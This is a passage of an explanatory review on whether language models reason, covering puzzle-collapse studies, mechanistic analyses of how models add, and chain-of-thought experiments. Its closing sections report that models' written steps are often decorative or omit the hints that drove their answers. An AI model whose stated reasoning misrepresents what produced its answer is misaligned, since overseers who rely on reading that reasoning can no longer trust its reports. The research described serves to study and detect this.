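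The Apple evidence on this point is also weaker for Checker Jumping, one of its two puzzles. The supplied algorithm was a trial-and-error search, which tries every legal move and backs up when stuck, so a model following it would still have had to find the solution.

Noise doesn't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The standard solution for 12 disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve 10, so something about the larger puzzle made the model fail on moves it could make in the smaller one. Raju and Netrapalli found a similar problem in ordinary addition, where their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, because the formula fitted again once the prompt specified a single method. If so, the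 model was adding numbers of many lengths correctly without applying one rule to all of them.

Where the trouble is mere slips, checking should cure it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a 20-disk puzzle into its 1,048,575 separate moves and asked a model for each one afresh. They repeated each question until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p and has one rival, the right answer wins with probability:

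- 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes would give about a one in three chance of solving the whole puzzle without error, and a lead of four would give about a 99% chance. The system made every move correctly using a fairly small, non-reasoning model. The researchers had decided how to divide the task, and a separate program kept track of it, so the result shows that the whole system can execute steps reliably, not that the model can plan.

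### Have newer models outgrown the problem?

In July 2026, Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Bubeck said models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue", but gave no figures and works for the company that makes them. The evidence on models giving up makes it plausible that a training quirk partly explains the results. Bubeck added that it would be interesting to revisit them, but as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a retest of the Apple puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model.

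The closest retest is *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026), which covers six models and nine puzzles. The models are slightly older than GPT‑5.5, which OpenAI announced the same month (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 23 April 2026). All six still collapsed, but at different points. In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 held up at the fourth level of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level, yet did best on logic puzzles that involve finding true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube.

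Utsho and colleagues concluded from the sudden drops that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, because they expected a model that truly follows an algorithm to get worse gradually and one that matches patterns to collapse. For the Tower of Hanoi, their own formula shows that a solver that follows the algorithm can also drop suddenly. If it gets each move right with probability p, it solves the whole puzzle with probability p^L, where L is the number of moves, and L doubles with every disk. As the table of disks and moves shows, a solver that gets one move in a hundred wrong goes from a 73% chance of success at five disks to 8% at eight. The uneven results across puzzles are better evidence for their view, since a general skill at following rules should carry over from one puzzle to another.

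Kambhampati, also speaking to Quanta Magazine, calls the number of steps a model can follow its "inference horizon". He says newer models have extended it mostly because they have more examples to draw on, not because they have learned the algorithms. A later retest with more disks could show how far the horizon has moved, but it couldn't by itself show why, since a model that had learned the algorithm would also get further.

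### One order, described twice

Counting how many disks a model can manage gives a single number for each model. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, combine growing size with a test of invariance. They published the method in October 2026 and tried it on people standing in a line. A short version might read:

- Bob is in front of Cara. Amy is in front of Bob. Cara is in front of Dan.
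- Is Amy in front of Dan?

The answer is yes. For each line, the researchers also write an equivalent description, in which "Amy is in front of Bob" may become "Bob is behind Amy" and the sentences come in a new order. The question and the answer stay the same. A model sees both versions, and each pair of answers falls into one of three groups:

- R is the share of pairs with both answers right.
- D is the share with both wrong.
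- U is the share with one right and one wrong.

The three add up to 1, and average accuracy is R + U/2. Accuracy alone doesn't show how consistent a model is. Half of the questions have the answer yes, so a program that always answers yes scores 50%, with R and D both at 50% and U at zero. A program that tosses a coin also scores 50%, but with R and D at 25% and U at 50%. Neither program understands the questions, although the first is perfectly consistent. Only a high R shows that a model is both right and unaffected by the wording.

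The lines ranged from 4 people to 1,024. With 4 people, GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 97.0% of pairs. With 1,024, it answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. In another 32.7%, it got one version right and the other wrong. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered its accuracy on the originals, across all sizes, from 93.1% to 70.9%, largely because it began answering yes too often. The same change helped one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

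GPT-4.1 answered without a chain of thought. GPT-5.4, a reasoning model, lets users choose how much it writes before answering. The table gives its accuracy on the two descriptions.

| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people: original | 4 to 1,024 people: rewritten | 2,048 people: original | 2,048 people: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
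| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

At high effort, the model was nearly perfect up to 1,024 people. At 2,048, it still got 94% right in the original wording but only 65% in the rewritten one. Its two answers agreed in 67% of pairs, so it got about 31% of pairs right only in the original wording and about 2% only in the rewritten one. The rewritten descriptions were therefore harder for the model, even though they contain the same information, and random variation doesn't explain the gap.

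When Jiang and Zhai increased the length to 2,048 people, they also changed how they composed the descriptions, so the drop could come from the length, the new composition or both. The low-effort results resemble Apple's shrinking chains of thought. On the rewritten descriptions of 2,048 people, the model wrote an average of 910 tokens, down from 1,545 on the shorter lines.

Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that a model can pass this test without linking the sentences into a chain, because the question always concerns the two people at the ends of the line. Everyone between them appears in two sentences, but Amy appears in only one, which puts her in front of Bob. Since Amy is at an end and in front of someone, she must be at the very front, and therefore in front of Dan. A model needs only one of the three sentences to work this out, and with 2,048 people it needs only one of 2,047. Passing therefore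 does not show multi-step inference.

A failure is also hard to interpret, because the model may have been unable to draw the conclusion, or only unable to find the right sentence among two thousand. Asking about two people in the middle of the line would rule out the shortcut, because the solver would have to follow the chain from one to the other.

### Could anyone pass at every size?

Jiang and Zhai say that a model has a competence only if it correctly answers every problem in a family, in every equivalent wording. They acknowledge that a finite set of tests can reveal a failure but can't prove competence, since the model might fail at the next size up. If the family has no largest member, it is also unclear whether anything could meet this condition.

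No physical reasoner could solve the Tower of Hanoi at every size. In legend, monks are working on a tower with 64 disks, which would take them about 585 billion years at one move per second. Errors also limit how many disks a reasoner can handle. A person who makes one slip in a thousand moves, and never checks, would finish ten disks about a third of the time and would practically never finish 15. A lower error rate would allow more disks, but any fixed risk per move makes failure nearly certain in a long enough puzzle. Raju and Netrapalli similarly point out that language models that never err on such tasks exist in theory, but need unlimited numerical precision and an unlimited chain of thought.

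Voting and checking help a great deal, since each extra vote in the system that Meyerson and colleagues built cuts the risk of error by a large factor. But the required lead in votes and the memory needed to record where the disks are must both grow with the puzzle. A reasoner that keeps either one fixed will fail at some size.

Taken literally, the all-sizes condition would mean that neither people nor models reason. Its defenders can reply that it describes competence, and that people fall short only in performance, because they lack time, paper or patience. But a model that runs out of tokens or makes one mistake in a thousand moves could be excused in the same way. A researcher who excuses people but not models would need evidence that their failures differ in kind.

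Some failures do look different in kind from human ones. A person who understands the Tower of Hanoi should do better with more time and paper, and would be unlikely to get the opening of a 12-disk puzzle wrong after making the same moves correctly with 10 disks. It also shouldn't matter much to someone with a pencil whether a puzzle is worded as "Amy is in front of Bob" or "Bob is behind Amy." These are only expectations, since neither Apple's team nor Jiang and Zhai tested their puzzles on people.

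## What happens inside a model when it adds

In the tests described so far, researchers infer a model's method from its answers, whereas in mechanistic analysis they look for the method inside the model. Addition suits this kind of analysis because researchers can compare the model's method with the standard procedure people use. Three teams have studied addition, partly in the same models, and their descriptions sound very different. One team described a collection of narrow rules, another something like a set of turning dials, and the third an estimate of the sum combined with its last digit. In all three studies, the models answered directly, without a chain of thought.

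### Probes, patches and graphs

Inside a model, each token has a long list of numbers that attention heads and neurons (the network's simple units) update at each layer. Researchers can read these numbers, change them, or map how some affect others.

Researchers study a model's internal computation with probes, small programs that learn to pick out one piece of information from the numbers at a single point in the network. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to find the answer to a sum in Llama3-8B, choosing among 1,000 possible answers. The probes succeeded reliably only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, which suggests the model produces the answer in its later layers. But a probe can pick up information the model never uses.

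Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular component when it adds. Researchers swap the component's activity between prompts such as "27 + 15 =" and "64 + 18 =". Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the swap can go in either direction. Inserting activity from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the model needs the component. Restoring the normal activity during a run on the altered prompt tests whether the component is enough to bring back the answer. In a cruder test, called ablation, researchers set a component's output to zero or to its average.

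Attribution graphs show which internal features drive a model's answer. Single neurons are hard to use for this because most respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to imitate the model's neurons using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units, called features, have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5". The graph shows how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the activity of others in producing one output token. Because the graph describes the second network, researchers treat it as a hypothesis and check it by changing the same features in the original model.

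### Narrow rules or turning dials

Nikankin and colleagues used 226 − 68 = 158 as their main example. One neuron in Llama3-8B becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron works out the answer, but their combined effect makes 158 the most probable. The team calls this a "bag of heuristics", meaning an unordered collection of simple rules.

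The researchers studied four models and all four basic operations. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for most of the model's performance, and 91% of these neurons fitted one of the team's types of rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29%, from 95%. The remaining rules still supported the right answer. When the model answered wrongly, the neurons gave the correct number slightly less support than usual, but there was no shortage of relevant rules.

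The second account concerns almost the same models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the internal state for a number a follows a regular formula:

- state = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), ...], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a fixed grid of multipliers. Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a circle that takes T steps to go round, like a dial. The plain a gives a position along a line, and a circle stretched along a line makes a helix, the shape of a spring. To add two numbers, the model would turn each dial by both amounts. For 27 + 15:

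| Steps in the circle | Turn for 27 | Turn for 15 | Total turn | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | ends in 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | 42 or 142 |

The position along the line rules out 142. Neighbouring numbers on the circle of 100 steps are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 42 into 41 or 43. The smaller circles help prevent this by keeping neighbours well apart.

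To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and then restored its original state by patching. In GPT-J, restoring the original state raised the model's score for the original answer by 8.34. Patching in a state calculated from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, and one from an ordinary polynomial by only 3.09. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the equals sign, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

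The researchers could not isolate the step that turns the helices. They suspect that the neurons use a rule from trigonometry, cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they observed only the two input helices and the correct output helix. The evidence was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models at addition, with 98.0% correct.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers counts as a heuristic in one account and as part of the two-step circle in the other. The remaining dispute is over whether the neurons form an organised whole.

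Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into separate groups, one for each size of circle. Within a group, each neuron contributes a small arrow, and the arrows add up to one that points to the right place on the circle. Switching off these 28 neurons cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. When the team switched off just the two neurons for odd and even, probability shifted from even answers to neighbouring odd ones, or the reverse.

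The model uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and months. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving the relevant activity from month questions into ordinary sums. The model then gave the expected total, such as 14, in over 60% of cases (counting some in which it answered 114). Since the same procedure works on both sums and calendars, it is more than a set of memorised answers.

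The model can also calculate correctly and still give the wrong answer. It had trouble with questions such as what month is twenty months after October. In 63% of the tests on questions it had got wrong, its internal state still held the correct total (30 in this example), so the mistake came in converting the total back to a month. A similar mistake might explain part of the poor results in base 9, where a model could add correctly in base 10 and then fail to convert the sum, but this study did not test other bases.

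### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their company, Anthropic. Their graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path uses only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to "the sum ends in 5". The answer is 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

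The step from 6 and 9 to 5 works like an entry in a memorised table. People who add in columns have usually memorised the same table, so this alone doesn't count against the model. The methods differ in the tens, where a person carries 1 and Claude relies on the estimate. The estimate picks out the right answer as long as it is off by less than 5. This method is sound for two-digit numbers. For six-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be off by less than 5, which is much harder, while column addition needs only more of the same small steps.

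Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in surprising places, including tables of astronomical measurements and a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model changed the year to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

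They also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation showed the same two paths as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately acquired its method of adding. Models do write out carrying when they work through longer sums step by step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines written solutions to 101 sums with four or six digits. The solutions contain hundreds of remarks such as "Write down 0, carry over 1".

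| Study | Models | Numbers | Main intervention | Method found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B | switching off the neurons for one rule | many narrow rules |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | 0 to 99 | replacing a number's state with a calculated helix | turning dials |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 to 99 | swapping the feature for a pair of last digits | an estimate plus a last digit |

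None of these methods uses a stored list of complete sums or column addition. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe Claude's addition as a coalition of paths, each supplying a constraint that would not be enough by itself. They note that the circles in Llama work similarly, since a position on the five-step circle can't distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19.

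### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answered Austin. A person would probably think of Texas first, but the model might have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin from its training text.

The graph contains both an indirect and a direct route from Dallas to Austin. In the indirect route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital and lead to Austin. Weakening the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model then gave the capitals of other states.

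The team then changed the middle step by replacing the features for Texas with the features for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. They left the word "Dallas" in the prompt. The model answered Sacramento, the capital of California.

Swapping the state gives better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because damage to a network can spoil its answers for many reasons. If the model really goes through the state, the swap should produce one particular new answer, and it did. The change from 1995 to 1998 in the journal reference is evidence of the same kind. Addition is harder to judge because its middle steps are unfamiliar. It's easy to guess beforehand that a model goes through Texas to get to Austin, but few people would have guessed that it adds by turning dials.

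The team found a similar middle step in a medical question about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and severe pain in the upper abdomen. Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit the other diagnosis it had represented, a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

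These examples show that a model can use an intermediate conclusion without writing it down. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin also shows that recall and inference can contribute to the same answer, so the question of which one the model used may have no simple answer.

### A direction for reasoning

Some researchers have looked for the difference between reasoning and memory itself. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They recorded each model's internal state at the end of a question, just before it began to answer, and compared two sets of questions:

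- r = average state on reasoning questions − average state on memory questions
- new state = old state + α × r

Here r is a direction in the model's internal space, and α sets how far the researchers push the state along it. A positive α makes the state more like the typical state for a reasoning question. The direction separated the two sets well, across subjects and in both English and Chinese. Programming problems, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary. The team reports that pushing towards reasoning improved accuracy on reasoning questions, and pushing the other way improved accuracy on memory questions.

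However, the researchers had sorted the questions before they looked inside the models. They labelled all of GSM8K as reasoning and a set of factual questions as memory. For a broader benchmark, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o score how much reasoning each question required. These labels don't show how a given model answers a question. As the contamination studies found, a model may have memorised the answer to a GSM8K problem, and its answer would still count as reasoning.

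The direction may therefore represent what kind of question the model has received. The steering results show that the direction affects the answers, but steering would probably also help a model that recognises a mathematics problem and prepares for one. A sharper test would check whether the model's states differ along this direction between problems it has memorised and new versions of them.

### Memorised errors that depend on the right answer

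In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) avoided the labelling problem by controlling what their models memorised. They trained small networks from scratch on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers and gave 5% of them random wrong answers. For example, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct one, so a model could learn it only by memorising it.

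At first, the network correctly answered even the sums with wrong labels, although it had never been shown their correct answers. Later in training it learned the wrong labels, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them while still solving new sums almost perfectly.

The researchers then converted the network's internal state at each layer into the first digit of the answer it would give at that point. Just before the last of the four layers, this produced the correct digit for about half of the wrongly labelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. After the last layer, it produced the memorised digit nearly every time. The network had apparently worked towards the right answer and then replaced it with the memorised one.

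A second task resembles the question about Dallas. The network learned facts such as that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, then had to name the person Adam's mentor has a crush on. Again, some of the training answers were wrong. When the researchers removed the information about Drew from the network's internal state, it recalled the memorised wrong answer much less well, even though reciting that answer doesn't require working out that the mentor is Drew. Du and colleagues conclude that memorisation builds on the general procedure instead of bypassing it.

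If large models work the same way, a recited answer is weak evidence that a model cannot solve the problem. That would fit the earlier result for Qwen2.5-Math, which had memorised some GSM8K answers and could also solve new versions of the problems. But these networks were tiny, and they had learned the general rule before they memorised the exceptions. Benchmark answers in training data are also usually correct, so memory and calculation give the same answer, and this method could not tell them apart.

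### How much the method can settle

Researchers have to decide what counts as reasoning before they look inside a model. Nikankin and colleagues say the models they studied add using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe nearly the same models as having learned a complex mathematical algorithm. More measurements would help show how the neurons work together, but not how orderly a procedure must be to count as reasoning.

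Queloz and Beckmann propose judging circuits by whether they deserve trust. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform a task. They consider a circuit good if it reflects the structure of the problem, activates reliably when needed, and determines the answer. This standard doesn't require a model to add as people do. The circuit in Llama that adds months and numbers meets most of the standard, but it doesn't determine the answer when the model gets the total right and then names the wrong month.

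The choice of examples also limits the conclusions. Nikankin and colleagues looked for their circuit using only problems the model solved correctly, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did the same in their patching experiments. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture a small fraction of what the model does. The imitation network leaves part of the activity unexplained, and the graphs don't explain why attention heads attend to the tokens they do. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that making a graph readable takes a lot of labelling and grouping by hand.

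A circuit that explains a task may not be the only one. When a sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that each completed this task perfectly with the rest of the model switched off. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. The researchers conclude that a circuit is one valid account of a task among many.

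Bayat Makou and colleagues are more cautious about calling such circuits different mechanisms. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five small models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others, and the researchers could exchange internal states between the groups. They suspect that the search keeps different parts of the same computation each time. Neither team studied addition, but their results suggest that three different diagrams of addition need not show three different methods.

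Most of the evidence also comes from models that are now old, small or both. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026) argues that mechanistic research has so far explained mainly narrow behaviours such as addition, and has not linked internal structures to an ability as broad as reasoning. The attention heads that follow abstract patterns, such as repeating the first word of a group, are a step towards such a link, but researchers found them in a very simple task.

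In 2026, researchers began to apply these tools to reasoning models and harder problems. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was made from. Reasoning models often write "Wait" and reconsider, and the graphs suggest that training produced this behavior by reusing representations the ordinary model already had. Overall, the extra training seems to have changed the model's computation relatively little.

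*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traces mistakes that models make on realistic benchmarks. In one mathematics problem, the prompt already contained a chain of reasoning, but it contributed very little to the model's wrong choice. Most of the contribution came from built-in biases, especially those linked to the marker that opens every text. The mistake came more from failing to use the logical steps than from misreading them. This single example can't show how often such failures happen.

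Other work tries to make the method practical on a larger scale. *ADAG* (2026) uses a language model to write the descriptions that people used to write, and tests this on questions about state capitals like the one about Dallas. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) draws graphs for selected tokens in a chain of thought and combines them into one graph for each sentence. Selection is necessary because each graph explains the choice of only one token, and a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers.

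## Do the written steps do the work? Experiments on chains of thought

A reasoning model's chain of thought is much easier to read than a graph of its internal features. Since these models appeared, many researchers have used a fifth definition, under which a model reasons if valid steps cause its answer. Claude's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 shows why researchers have to test the written steps instead of trusting them.

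### Reasoning as a search

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search for a connection between a question and its answer by way of intermediate ideas, a view they find in the philosopher John Locke. The solver starts from a problem x and passes through a series of states:

- s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), s₃ = f₃(s₂), ...

Each f is a step that the solver chooses based on the state it has reached. The solver stops at the first state that solves the problem. Neither the steps nor their number is fixed in advance. In a treasure hunt, for example, each note gives the location of the next, and the players don't know how many notes there are until they find the treasure.

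A language model cannot carry out every such search in a single pass, the computation that produces one token. A pass goes through a fixed number of layers, say 40, whatever the question. The network can do many things in parallel within a layer, which allows some shortcuts, but a long enough search would need more sequential steps than the layers provide. If the model writes down its progress, the next pass can start from there. In an idealised mathematical setting, a network allowed to write t tokens can simulate any t-step computation.

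This argument concerns problems of unlimited length. One pass is enough for a short search, such as going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Nwadike and colleagues also accept that reasoning can happen out of sight, as it did when Stephen Hawking could no longer speak. They prefer written steps because outsiders can check them. What a chain of thought shows about a model's reasoning depends on four separate properties:

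- **Validity:** is each step correct, and does it follow from the earlier ones?
- **Influence:** does changing a step change the answer?
- **Necessity:** does the model need the steps to reach the answer?
- **Disclosure:** do the steps mention what influenced the answer?

A student who copies an answer and then writes a perfect proof has valid steps that had no influence on the answer.

### Records of the wrong maze

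The validity of written steps is hard to judge in ordinary prose, so Kambhampati's group used a task in which a program could check every step. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models with about 380 million weights to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each model wrote a record of a search before giving its path, in the style of A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first.

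The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths but shuffled the search records, so that each maze came with the record from a different maze. They trained separate models on two kinds of maze, one with corridors that never form loops and one with scattered walls.

| Records in the training data | Corridor mazes solved | Valid records among these | Open mazes solved | Valid records among these |
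|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| From a different maze | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |

A model trained on paths alone solved only 10.0% of the corridor mazes, so writing a record helped greatly even when the record had nothing to do with the maze. As the researchers shuffled a larger share of the records, accuracy fell at first and then recovered. They suggest that the models benefit from a consistent pattern, whatever it means. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), the group uses these results to argue against treating such text as thought.

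Reinforcement learning weakened the link further. It raised the accuracy of the open-maze model trained on correct records from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid records among its correct answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This is consistent with comments to Quanta Magazine by Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, who questioned whether such training encourages models to write faithful chains of thought.

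The experiment shows that text can improve a model's answers without being about the problem, but not that the models trained on correct records didn't use the records they wrote. In the corridor mazes, 97.7% of the correct paths came with an entirely valid record, even though one bad entry among hundreds was enough to fail the check. A maze of fixed size may also not require a long sequential search, so the argument about treasure hunts may not apply to it. The models were small, but the team reports largely consistent results after training Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, on the same data.

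### Steps that seem to change nothing

To measure influence, researchers can alter a step and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this with reasoning models on mathematics problems. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with and without the change:

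- N = P(original answer, step intact) − P(original answer, step altered), with the earlier steps intact
- S = the same difference, with the earlier steps altered too
- score = (|N| + |S|) / 2

N measures whether the answer depends on the step when the rest of the chain is sound, and S measures whether the step can support the answer when the rest is not. Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.70 in the first case and from 0.30 to 0.20 in the second. The step's score is the average of the two drops, 0.15. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less.

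On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this standard, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these decorative steps were self-checks. When the researchers corrupted the steps before a self-check, the model might give a wrong answer even though the check itself was correct.

The researchers also deleted steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains and asked for the answer again. Accuracy mostly held up when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones.

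Both tests can miss steps that mattered earlier. A step that sets up the approach may not improve an immediate guess, yet it can shape everything the model writes afterwards. Deleting it from the finished chain may then leave the answer unchanged, because the later steps already build on it. Training gives better evidence that models can do without some of the text. After training on 300 shortened chains, the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B kept its 88% accuracy on MATH while its average chain shrank from 732 tokens to 488. That is a cut of a third, although the paper describes it as 66%, which is roughly the share that remained.

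Altering a step may also change how the model solves the problem. Kang, Musker and colleagues (*Schrödinger's CoT*, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on 256 sums of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the written steps are 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. If a researcher changes the second 511 to 611, a model that relies on that number should continue with 641.

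On average, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final total, it gave the original answer about half the time, so it must have been getting that answer from somewhere other than the altered number. The researchers then let the model continue writing after an alteration and classified 60 of the results by hand. In 44, the model openly corrected the error. In 14, it reached the right answer without acknowledging the error, sometimes by inventing a step to cancel it. For example, after the researchers put a wrong number into 252 + 175, the model wrote "252 + 500 - 325". In the other two results, it carried the error through to a wrong answer.

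Kang and colleagues suspected that the model was detecting the altered numbers and relying on them less. They repeated the test on the second addition in the chain while forcing the attention heads to behave as they had on unaltered sums. The model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention could adjust. When the heads were forced to behave as they had on other altered sums, the model followed the altered number only 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention did not by itself cause the increase.

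The step therefore seems to have more influence in normal use than an ordinary alteration test suggests. Zhao and colleagues altered numbers in much the same way, so they may have counted some working steps as decorative. But fixing a model's attention also departs from normal use, so 73.3% may be too high.

### Easy problems and hard ones

Kang and colleagues chose three-digit sums because the model might be able to solve them without writing anything, so it was unclear whether it used the steps it wrote. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested harder problems in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They cut chains of thought short at various points and had three models based on DeepSeek-R1 answer immediately. On school problems taken from GSM8K, the models could often give the right answer before it appeared in their written steps, and in English they got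 roughly a fifth of the problems right with no written steps at all. Averaged over all the cut-off points, the largest model's success in English was 0.75 out of 1 on the school problems but only 0.18 on AIME competition problems. Memorised answers explain some of the early success, but after allowing for them, Liu and colleagues still found signs of unwritten calculation in English and other widely used languages.

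*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu et al., 2026) looked for the final answer in models' internal states while the models wrote out their reasoning. Early in the chain, those states contained at most a rough indication of the answer. On tasks that combine several operations, a clear signal appeared only at the end. So models seem to need written steps much more for hard problems than for easy ones.

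Producing text before answering can help a model even when the words themselves don't matter. In 2024, researchers at New York University trained a small model to decide whether a list contained three numbers that added up to zero. On longer lists, it did better when it produced a string of dots before answering. The dots record no intermediate results, so they can't carry a search forward from one pass to the next, but they give the network extra places to calculate in parallel. The model needed specially designed training to learn this, so the result is only weak evidence that ordinary models use words in the same way. But it shows that better accuracy doesn't prove that the words matter. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful.

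### What the steps leave out

A chain of thought can be valid and affect the model's answer, yet still omit something important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the researchers concluded that it had used the hint. In those cases, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's did so 39% of the time.

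These omissions don't prove that the written steps had no effect on the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), cited by Nwadike and colleagues, argue that such tests confuse causing an answer with fully explaining it. A hint may lead a model to write arguments for A, and those arguments may then produce the answer. The written steps would then influence the answer without disclosing the hint's role.

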